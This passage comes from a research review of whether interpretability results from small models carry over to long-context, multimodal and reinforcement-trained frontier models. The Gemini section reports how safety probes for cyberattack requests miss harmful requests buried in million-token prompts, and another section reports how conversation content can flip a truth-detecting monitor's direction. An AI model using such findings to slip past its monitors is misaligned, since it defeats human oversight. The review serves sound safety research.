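In the "Anna Oslo" example, a match score of 4 gave "Oslo" a weight of 0.93 among five tokens. If every other token still scores 0, the same match gets a weight of 0.05 among 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 among a million. Keeping the weight at 0.93 would take a score of 9.5 at 1,000 tokens and 16.4 at a million, so the required score grows with the logarithm of the length.

*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model to analyse how much attention scores should be scaled up as the context grows. With too little scaling, all tokens collapse towards a single direction, and with too much, attention stops mixing information between tokens. The boundary between these two failures is at multiplying the scores by log n, where n is the number of tokens. This turns the exponentiated score eˢ into nˢ, so a strong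 match can keep pace with the growing number of competing tokens. Alibaba's Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, use scaling of this kind.

A head's attention weights can change with context length even when its attention scores don't, and a length correction changes the scores too. A fixed threshold on attention weight may therefore identify an induction head in a 50-token prompt but miss it in a long one.

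### Activations move away from the training data

A probe or SAE trained on one set of activations may not work on activations that look different. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the number of concepts a model represents grows over the course of a text, while standard SAEs assume the same sparsity at every position. If an SAE keeps 100 features active and a late token carries 200 concepts, the SAE has to drop some, and it may drop different ones for two nearly identical activations.

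The size of the shift may depend on the layer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) used reasoning tasks of adjustable length and found that activations in the last layer became sparser as the input grew, while those in the middle layers changed little. This is mildly reassuring because researchers usually attach probes and SAEs to the middle layers, but what activations represent can change even if their sparsity doesn't.

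In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. For each question, they subtracted the classifier's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. The sum of these differences, called the margin, is positive if the classifier's direction still separates true from false and negative if the direction has flipped.

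The team first used a prompt to tell the model it was "opposite day", and the margin turned negative within a few turns. The direction might have tracked the answer the model was expected to give rather than the true one, so the team refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training set. They then replayed a conversation about the model's consciousness and another in which the model came to describe itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly constant for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

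These conversations were short, so their content caused the flip rather than the number of tokens. But a long agent transcript contains much more content that could have this effect. A monitor that relied on such a direction could classify a false statement as factual because of what came earlier in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering with the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

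### Probes on Gemini

The most direct test of context length comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*) trained probes on activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results don't depend on a proxy because they come from the closed model itself.

The probes were trained on about 3,200 mostly short prompts, and the short attacks all had fewer than 10,000 tokens. Each probe's decision threshold was chosen on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The long test prompts were made by packing related code repositories around a request. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

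| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using only the highest score per head | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe with a rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
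| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every long attack because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score +9 and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is +1.5, and the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, and the probe misses the attack. The attention probe uses a weighted average, which helps on short prompts, but its softmax also spreads the weight over more tokens as prompts get longer.

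Taking only the highest score solves this, but then one odd token among a million is enough to trigger a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues use a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. A single odd token is less likely to trigger this probe, but a request spanning several tokens still can.

The team trained the rolling-window probe only on short prompts. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. After the team removed overlaps with the training data, at most 436 long attacks remained, so the gap between 3.03% and 1.34% amounts to a few prompts.

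These results suggest that the representation of the harmful request persisted in million-token contexts, and that most of the failure came from how the probes combined their scores. That is encouraging for linear directions, but only when the relevant content is in one place. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of a separate set of conversations in which the harmful intent emerged over several turns. Only 41 training prompts were of that kind, so the cause could be scarce data or the ten-token window.

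### Retrieval heads

The best-studied circuit component at long range is the retrieval head, a close relative of the induction head. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified these heads with needle-in-a-haystack tests at lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. A head counted as a retrieval head if, for at least 10% of the needle's tokens, it attended most to that token in the context as the model wrote it out. Roughly 5% of all heads met this threshold.

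The team compared Llama 2 7B with a version further trained to extend its context from 4,000 to 80,000 tokens, and found largely the same retrieval heads in both. Across the models they studied, retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between different model families. In this case, a detail found in a short-context model carried over to a long-context model derived from it.

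Disabling about 50 retrieval heads brought every model's needle score below 50, while disabling random heads did much less damage. Disabling the retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, but not answers given directly from memory. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) reports that training on pairs of responses produced with and without retrieval heads improved long-context performance in four models from three families. The models whose retrieval scores were concentrated in fewer heads gained most.

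Those heads all belong to models that use softmax attention in every layer. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained hybrid models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters, first on texts of 4,000 tokens and then on texts of 32,000. By default, one layer in four used softmax attention over the whole text, as in Qwen3.5 and roughly as in Kimi K3.

To see which heads retrieve, they trained models that mix softmax heads with and without rotary position encoding in the same layer. The heads without rotary encoding were more likely to have the needed token among their 64 most attended positions, and more of them counted as retrieval heads. However, adding random noise to the heads with rotary encoding hurt performance on long-context tasks more than adding it to the heads without. Finding the retrieval heads therefore identifies only part of the mechanism,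 consistent with Zeng and colleagues' finding that linear layers determine what the model looks up.

As the text grew, attention in the softmax heads without position encoding spread more evenly, while the linear layers drew on a narrower range of tokens. K3's softmax layers also lack position encoding, so their attention may spread in the same way over long texts, unless the model corrects for it.

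A comparison at a single length can also mislead. After training at 4,000 tokens, hybrids with sliding-window layers handled longer texts better than those with linear layers. After further training at 32,000, the hybrids with linear layers did better. Liu and colleagues also built a windowed form of linear attention that found every needle at 64,000 tokens after training only at 4,000. But they measured retrieval by individual heads at 4,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show that the same heads retrieve the needles at 64,000. The retrieval score would need to be redefined for DeepSeek-V4 because its compressed attention works on blocks.

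### Long documents and agent transcripts

The number of active SAE features grows with every token. If 128 features are active per token in each of four layers, a million tokens produce 512 million active features, far too many to inspect. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and trains the SAE on that average. Each turn then has about 128 active features per layer, however long it is.

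They trained these SAEs on Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary chat data and then applied them to two documents of 26,920 and 30,023 tokens, about 150 times longer than the average training example. For a computer graphics paper, the features included ones for computer graphics and academic writing, while an ordinary SAE missed the graphics. The two documents are the longest texts in which any of the SAE studies discussed here read features from a single pass. They show that the method can work, but the team picked both by hand from about 50, so we can't tell how often it does.

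Averaging has the same weakness as the linear probe on Gemini. An AI judge that used feature descriptions to pick a text out of ten candidates succeeded 95% of the time with the strongest per-token features, but only 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged ones. The averaged features described a turn's topic and style more completely, but they would probably be a poor way to find one harmful sentence in a long document.

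Der and colleagues also built an attribution graph, a map of how features influence later features and the output, for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused and later produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and then to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they checked such graphs by intervening on features, the predicted and measured effects agreed less as conversations grew from two to six turns. They did not run this check at 14 turns.

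Agent transcripts are longer still. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of the strategy board game Diplomacy, each about 50,000 tokens long. They split the transcripts into windows of 1,024 tokens, ran Gemma 3 27B on each window, and recorded its SAE features. The player was a different model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, so the features describe the text of the transcript rather than the player's internal state. If a player broke a promise made 20,000 tokens earlier, no window would contain both events.

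The evaluation also favoured short-range patterns. Judges saw 250-token samples and had to decide which came from later in training. Hypotheses based on groups of SAE features helped them 90% of the time, compared with 21% for hypotheses that an AI model wrote after reading summaries of whole games. One hypothesis that did not help was that players proposed pacts with powers they secretly planned to attack, which a 250-token sample could hardly reveal.

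*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes SAEs for whole spans of text, but its method also processes each span separately and blocks attention between spans. The resulting features can summarise a passage, but they can't reflect anything the model carried over from earlier in the document.

### What has and hasn't reached long contexts

| Kind of finding | Longest context tested |
|---|---|
| Probe for a harmful request | about 1,000,000 tokens |
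| Retrieval heads in ordinary transformers | 50,000 tokens |
| Turn-averaged SAE features | 30,000 tokens |
| Sparse attention tracing | 20,000 tokens |
| Retrieval heads in hybrids, measured head by head | 4,000 tokens |

Most other findings in the earlier sections have no comparable test. Nobody seems to have checked whether the labels for experts are still accurate hundreds of thousands of tokens into a document, whether V4-Flash mixes its streams the same way that far in, or how an ordinary SAE's reconstruction error changes with position.

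A good first test would use the Address blocks that Zeng and colleagues found in Qwen3.5. A researcher could put 100,000 tokens of unrelated text between the dictionary and the question, then transplant the block's output at the last token as before. The test would show whether the same block still directs the lookup when the answer is far away, and it requires no stored attention patterns.

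## Do text-only findings hold in natively multimodal models?

GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B read only text, but most frontier models also read images. Does a circuit or feature found in a text-only model process text the same way in a model that also learned from images? Does it also work on images, so that a feature for dogs responds to a photo of a dog? The answers probably depend on when and how the model learned to read images.

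### Adapters and joint training

The adapter design adds images to a finished language model:

1. A vision encoder, usually a transformer, splits an image into patches and computes a vector for each. Developers normally train it beforehand on another task, such as matching images with captions.
2. An adapter, often a single matrix or a small MLP, converts these vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors.
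3. The language model processes the results, called image tokens, in one sequence with the text tokens.
4. Developers train the adapter and sometimes fine-tune the language model too.

Training only a vision adapter leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so everything researchers found on text prompts still holds. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows that this can work at large scale. With about 50 million adapter parameters, a frozen text-only model with 743 billion parameters scored 71.4% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images.

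In joint training, the language model learns from a mixture of text and images from the start. It can still have a vision encoder, which the developer trains along with it. Other jointly trained models take in raw image patches, or read images as codes from a fixed vocabulary and can generate those codes the way they generate words.

Many recent models fall between the two designs.

| Model | How images enter | When the language model first trained on images |
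|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | separately trained encoder | after its text training |
| Kimi K2.5 | encoder | after its text training, in about 15 trillion further tokens of text and images |
| Gemma 4, all sizes but 12B | encoder with frozen weights | during pre-training |
| Kimi K3 | encoder trained from scratch | jointly with the encoder |
| Gemma 4 12B | raw patches through one matrix | during pre-training, from scratch |

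The K2.5 entry comes from its model card (Kimi, 2026) and the Gemma entries from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. K3's encoder has 401 million parameters. According to *MoonViT V2*, a page that hosts a copy of the encoder, it was trained from random weights using only the language model's next-token prediction objective.

Qwen3.5 is harder to classify. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes an encoder followed by a single step that maps its output into the language model, which then processes images and text together. This description of the architecture doesn't show whether the language model was trained on text first.

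Google calls Gemini 3 Pro natively multimodal but has disclosed little more. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini among the models with parallel encoders for images and sound. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as having a multimodal encoder trained end to end. If both second-hand descriptions are right, Gemini 2.5 Flash is close to K3 in this respect.

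### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations from text alone. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that the researchers still found multimodal features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to images of it.

This result showed that a large closed model can share some features between text and images. It didn't show how many, because an SAE trained on text would not be expected to learn features that occur only in images. Anthropic has not published how Claude 3 Sonnet learned to read images, so the result can't be attributed to either design.

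A shared feature doesn't mean that the model represents images and text alike. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, the first separating images from text and the second separating happy from sad:

- happy sentence (0, 1), sad sentence (0, −1)
- happy image (10, 1), sad image (10, −1)

The happy image is 10 units from the happy sentence, with a cosine similarity of 0.1, but only 2 units from the sad image. Yet the step from sad to happy is (0, 2) for both text and images, so an SAE feature that reads the second entry responds equally to the happy sentence and the happy image. If the same SAE had been trained only on text, where the first entry is always zero, it would reconstruct the images badly.

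### What adapter models show

Most studies use adapter models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of SAE features for images and for text about the same object in LLaVA 1.5. The sets overlapped for most of the objects examined, though the paper calls this analysis preliminary. By contrast, *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) reports that SAEs can learn different directions for the same concept in images and in text.

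Studies disagree about where in the network image information becomes readable as words. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that early layers mostly build the meaning of the text and image information is used later, while the image tokens change little from layer to layer. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to image tokens from a picture of a plate and found that they decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

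The choice of tool may explain much of this delay. *LatentLens* (2026) compares each image token with the vectors of words in the context of a sentence, instead of with the unembedding. For a patch showing a church tower, this gave accurate descriptions such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer, whereas the logit lens gave some readable words, but only in late layers.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) synthesised images from Gemma 3's representations of text descriptions, covering hundreds of concepts and seven layers. At layer 1, more than half of the images for animals, activities and seasons already had recognisable features of the concept. Therefore, even if the logit lens can read image representations only in late layers, this is weak evidence that they align with text only in those layers.

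A model can also share a concept between text and images without using the same circuit for both. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models often use separate sets of components for the image and text versions of the same task. For example, disabling a counting circuit found with text prompts might leave the model able to count objects in photos.

Adapter models are likely to overstate how much natively multimodal models share features between text and images. A frozen language model can use image information only if the adapter writes it in directions that the model's weights already read, so training the adapter pushes images towards existing text features. Joint training removes this constraint because the model's weights can also adapt to images.

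### What jointly trained models show

In an encoder-free model, the early layers have to do the encoder's work. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) tested this in Gemma 4 12B with images of 31 kinds of things, such as cows and sirens. They trained a probe at each layer to identify the thing from the average of the image tokens. Accuracy rose from 8.4% at the input to 95.5% at layer 21 of 48. In Qwen3-VL, which has a separate encoder, accuracy was already 94.2% at the input.

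They also added random noise to the image tokens after one layer at a time and asked the model whether the thing shown was alive. Noise at any layer up to 22 reduced accuracy to about 64.5%, which a model would get by always giving the more common answer. Noise from layer 24 on reduced accuracy very little, so other positions had already received the information needed to answer. In Chameleon, a model that Meta trained on text and image codes together, this transfer came much earlier, around layers 8 to 11.

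Harwath and colleagues found that Gemma 4 12B processes text, images and sound largely separately in its early layers. They ran each question's text, image and sound through the early layers in isolation, then joined the results and ran the remaining layers on them. Accuracy stayed near its normal 40.4% when they joined the results by about layer 12, but fell to chance (25%) when they joined them much later.

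In those early layers, the same neurons and heads process words and raw patches, so a label derived from text may describe only part of what a neuron does. This problem is probably smaller for Kimi K3, whose encoder does much of the patch processing before the language model starts. A small test by Harwath and colleagues suggests that the problem may be limited even in Gemma. They trained separate models to imitate its first 12 layers on sound, and one with about 7% as many parameters kept most of the performance on speech tasks.

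The two jointly trained models also differ in how similarly they represent images and text. Ogata and Nakashima took the 20 directions in which representations of each input type vary most and measured the overlap between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma's overlap started at 0.06, the score for random sets in that model, and peaked at 0.53 in layer 19, shortly before the text positions stopped depending on the image tokens. Chameleon's never exceeded 0.09. Each measurement used only 124 images, and the paper's full comparison of text, images and sound covers only Gemma.

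### A single token as the gateway

Chameleon also keeps images and text apart as measured by cosine similarity. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) found a similarity below 0.10 between image and text tokens at every layer of Chameleon. In a LLaVA model built on a pretrained language model, the similarity rose to 0.5 in the last layers.

To find out how text positions get information about the image despite this separation, Serra and colleagues blocked attention from the text to particular positions. The table shows the models' scores for captioning photos, where higher is better. Emu3, like Chameleon, learned text and image codes together.

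| Model | Nothing blocked | Marker after the image blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon 7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In the jointly trained models, Chameleon and Emu3, most of the information from the image passes through one token that marks the image's end. Replacing that token's activation with one from a picture of another animal made the other animal the likelier answer in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA. A researcher who focused on the image tokens because of results from LLaVA would therefore look mostly in the wrong place in Chameleon.

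Joint training may not be the cause of the gateway. Serra and colleagues list three candidates: joint training, the goal of generating images, and image codes that capture local detail instead of meaning. Two other models in the study, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images but started from finished language models, and both spread the information over many tokens. Generating images is therefore not enough to produce the gateway. But Janus and VILA-U also use encoders that capture more meaning, so either joint training or the image codes could still be the cause.

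Harwath and colleagues studied Inkling-Small, an MoE model from Thinking Machines Lab that reads raw patches. They found that its image and sound tokens hardly changed when the other inputs changed, but the tokens marking the boundaries between inputs did, starting at about layer 12. This resembles the gateway, although nobody has run the blocking experiment on this model.

### Do steering directions transfer?

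*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of shared directions. It uses three models that generate both text and images with the same weights: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). For each of eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, the researchers computed one vector from 100 contrasting pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images, in each case by averaging the difference in activations across the pairs. They then added the text vector to the model while it generated images, and the image vector while it generated text.

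An AI judge decided whether the output had shifted in the intended direction. For images, the team computed

recovery = (effect of the text vector on images) / (effect of the image vector on images),

and the reverse for text. In the middle layers of UniAR, recovery averaged 84% for images and 74% for text. Emotion transferred well in both directions. Size transferred from text to images but poorly the other way, and left against right hardly transferred at all. Some transfers were odder. A vector for French against English text produced images with mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters.

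UniAR's activations resemble the two-entry example. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues found that the average activations for happy sentences and happy images were over ten times as far apart as those for happy and sad images. But the happy–sad vector from text and the one from images had a cosine similarity of 0.47. Image and text tokens can therefore have low similarity, as in Chameleon, and still share directions.

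Results from the other two models are harder to interpret. In Emu3.5, text vectors recovered more than 100% of the effect on images, even though the text and image vectors were nearly at right angles for every concept except colour. This is partly because Emu3.5's image vectors steered images weakly, which makes the denominator of the recovery score small. A high score can therefore occur even when the text and image vectors don't share a direction. The team also chose models that share weights between text and image generation, regardless of how their training began, so the study can't separate the effects of joint training from those of later fusion.

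Facts may transfer from text to images less well than moods do. Gao and colleagues (2026), whose work the steering paper cites, edited knowledge on the text side of natively multimodal models and found that the changes mostly did not appear in generated images.

Tools for reading hidden states can also disagree across modalities. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) decoded the same hidden states into words and into pictures while models answered questions about unnamed objects. In SenseNova-U1, both readouts revealed the object for most questions. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens recovered the object's name, but the pictures did not show the object.

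None of these studies recorded which experts process image tokens. If images and text occupy separate regions of the residual stream, a router could easily send them to different experts, though its choices might not depend on that difference. Logging the router's choices for photos and their captions in Inkling-Small would show whether the two go to different experts in that model, and would take only modest resources.

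### The comparison that is missing

Most of the evidence on joint training from model internals comes from Chameleon, Emu3, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small. These models differ from the adapter models in size, data and image format as well as training order. None of the studies examined K3, and those on Qwen3.5's circuits used text prompts.

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) show how to compare multimodal designs fairly. They trained models of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters from scratch on the same data with the same total compute, varying only how images entered the model. An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as one trained beforehand. Models without an encoder were worse at answering questions about images but similar on text.

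In one of the study's side experiments, models that saw only text for the first 25–75% of training did clearly worse on image questions, even with the same total number of images. This suggests that the order of training matters, but the study measured performance, not internal computation.

The missing experiment would apply interpretability methods to models like these:

1. Train one model on text alone, one on text first and a mixture later, and one on the mixture throughout. Use the same architecture, the same text and several random seeds.
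2. Freeze a copy of the text-only model and attach an adapter.
3. In all four, measure the similarity between text-derived and image-derived directions, the layer at which noise on image tokens stops mattering, and whether the same heads handle a task in both formats.
4. Apply an SAE trained on the text-only model's activations to the frozen copy, and train new SAEs on text in the other two. Check which text features reappear and which respond to images.

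The models should include an MoE version, because Brown and colleagues used dense ones. A well-funded laboratory could train models with a few billion parameters, but most academic groups could not.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) makes a cheaper partial test possible already. It extended open text models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to images and sound through further pre-training. Comparing the 8-billion model before and after on the same text prompts would show which of its text circuits remained, but not whether the others changed because of images or because of more training.

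## What does large-scale reinforcement learning change inside a model?

The usual proxy models lack the reinforcement learning that taught most frontier models to write out their reasoning before answering. Much of what researchers know about where a model makes a decision, and how to change it, therefore comes from models that answer immediately.

### Sample, score, update, repeat

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) divides the method into three ingredients: a base model, a set of prompts, and a reward function that scores each output. With mathematics problems, one round works as follows:

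1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. An update to the weights makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The next round starts from the updated model.

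In its simplest form, the update is

change in weights ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(sᵢ),

where rᵢ is the reward for solution sᵢ, r̄ is the average reward for that problem, and ∇ log p(sᵢ) is the change in the weights that would make sᵢ more likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, r̄ is 0.25, so each correct solution counts with a factor of 0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. What the base model can already do, even rarely, therefore limits what this training can teach it.

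The reward also applies to the whole solution, so if a solution is correct, training reinforces a "Wait" that adds nothing as strongly as a sentence that corrects an error.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

*Select and Improve* (2026) examined reinforcement learning for mathematics and found that no new reasoning patterns appeared. Most of the improvement came from the model choosing better among patterns it had learned in pre-training. Other findings are mixed. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which base models matched their trained versions when given enough attempts at each problem, but also work in which trained models produced solutions that the base model never did.

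Several studies suggest that the change inside the model can be small. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-1 version of the weight update recovers much of the trained model's reasoning behaviour. A rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it needs only 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that training a single steering vector at one layer recovered a substantial part of the gain from full training, and that this worked at many layers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added only a few attention heads to the circuits for competition problems.

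Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with reinforcement learning and used a crosscoder to compare each model's features before and after this training. This avoids the problem with using crosscoders on separately trained models, because each trained model starts as a copy of its base model.

Each feature's score is the length of its vector for the trained model divided by the summed lengths of its vectors for both models. A score of 0 means the feature exists only in the base model, 0.5 means the two models share it equally, and 1 means it exists only in the trained model. Most features scored close to 0.5, and very few scored near 0 or 1. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. If results at this scale generalize, most features that researchers find in a base model should still be there after reinforcement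 learning.

Shi and colleagues also looked for features behind the trained models' gains outside mathematics. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and selected the features whose activation rose most across five such tests, 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14–46% of those questions. Forcing them on in the base models corrected 13–56% of the answers.

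These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Several of the gains are no better than chance, because a model that guesses among four options also corrects a quarter of its wrong answers. The trained models also generalised little, improving by less than five points in eight of the ten comparisons outside mathematics. The largest gain, from 20.1% to 50.5% on a five-option test of common sense, started from about the score expected from guessing, so the base model may have had trouble with the answer format rather than with the questions.

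All of these experiments used fairly small models and short training runs. Frontier developers train for much longer and on many more tasks, which could change more of the model.

### Steering DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on a much larger reasoning model, the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two SAEs, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Some of their features represent behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. SAEs could therefore be applied to R1, but steering with their features did not work as it usually does in chat models.

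Researchers usually steer a chat model from the first token of its response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Raising a feature for division after that phrase could change how R1 handled the prompt "What is 1024 times 2?".

Goodfire hypothesizes that these openings were so common in R1's training that the model treats them as part of the prompt. Consistent with this, more than 95% of R1's English reasoning began with "Okay,", and attention sinks, which normally appear at the start of a response, appeared near the end of the opening phrase. Neither observation tests the hypothesis directly, but one could do so by making R1 begin with an unusual sentence and checking whether steering then works earlier or later.

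In a typical chat model, strengthening a feature for dogs produces more and more text about dogs until the output becomes incoherent. Surprisingly, for some features in R1, the added behaviour appeared and then disappeared as the strength rose, and the original behaviour returned before the text became incoherent at still higher strengths. For example, a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened R1's thinking about the meaning of life at some strengths but not at higher ones.

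Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects when its activations are badly disturbed and compensates, and that reasoning training may encourage this because it rewards noticing a failed approach. The company had not yet systematically studied how often the reversal occurs or what causes it.

Recovery from steering doesn't require this kind of training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered chat models with features unrelated to the question. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while amplifying a feature for body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It recovered this way in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, while four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered responses contained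 a restart.

In Llama, recovery was most common at moderate steering strength, and stronger steering led to repetition. In R1, stronger steering brought the original behaviour back. These may be different phenomena, so McKenzie and colleagues' results weaken Goodfire's explanation but don't refute it.

Expert routing could also explain the reversal, since R1 is an MoE model and changes in routing made steering Mixtral much less reliable. Repeating Goodfire's experiment with the original routes held fixed would test this explanation. Running it on DeepSeek-V3, R1's counterpart with less reasoning training, would show whether the reversal comes from the training.

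### Reasoning features and cue words

A feature that is active when a model backtracks could represent the change of approach or just respond to the word "Wait". Researchers often find reasoning features by comparing activations on written reasoning with activations on ordinary text, but they can't determine from this comparison which of the two a feature is doing.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran two tests on the 100 sparse autoencoder features in each configuration that best separated reasoning text from web text. They used six models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1.

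1. They found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the features became more active.
2. For features that passed, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected. It then wrote text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it should not. It had up to ten rounds to find examples of both.

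None of the 248 features in the second test met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The team also proposes a reason SAEs would favour cue words. Suppose reasoning adds 1 along a direction for "wait" and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions, which vary with the content. Both parts have the same total length, 1. An SAE with a sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.2, from every feature strength and sets any negative result to zero. The "wait" feature survives at 0.8, while the other 100, which carry the reasoning, disappear.

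This is a strong reason not to name a feature after the text that activates it, but it doesn't show that R1 has no reasoning features. The word test counted even small increases. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, 45 features responded, but only 23 responded strongly. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, so a text used to test a feature for abandoning an approach might never have shown the approach being abandoned. It would help to know how often the second test rejects features whose meaning nobody disputes, because ten rounds of deliberate attempts could probably make some of those fail too.

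The choice of model also matters. The distilled Llama was the only one of the six models trained on R1's reasoning, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that distilled models learn something different from models trained with reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have run the two tests on Goodfire's R1 features.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, make the best case that SAEs can find reasoning behaviours. They split the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 into steps and trained an SAE on the activations at the breaks between them. Removing the component along a direction for reflection, in which a model re-examines earlier steps, made the model reflect and write less, and adding to it had the opposite effect. They found similar effects for backtracking and in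 Qwen3-8B.

Because this SAE reads the break between steps, it can't simply detect "Wait" in the current token, but it could still detect that the model is about to write it. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a cue-word feature can also change how a model writes, so a change in the amount of reflective text doesn't establish what the feature represents. A better test is whether steering towards backtracking makes a model abandon wrong approaches more often than correct ones.

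### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Some reasoning models can also answer directly, so the two modes can be compared within one set of weights. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained one SAE on layer 13 activations from when the model wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and another on activations from when it left the reasoning section empty. They then looked at the 20 most active features in each.

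With thinking, these features had a lower average activation (about 9.0 against 11.7) but a higher maximum (about 75 against 60). On easy problems, one feature supplied 82 of the 100 strongest activations with thinking, while the top feature without thinking supplied 37. On hard problems, one feature supplied all 100 in both modes. The team concludes that thinking relies on a few strongly activated features regardless of difficulty, while direct answering spreads activation across more features and adapts to the problem.

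Part of this contrast may come from the SAEs. Both kept exactly 20 features per token by the end of training, so the number of active features could not differ between modes. The two SAEs were also trained on different amounts of data (108 million tokens against 65 million) with different settings, and their features need not match. Training one SAE on both modes would make the comparison fairer.

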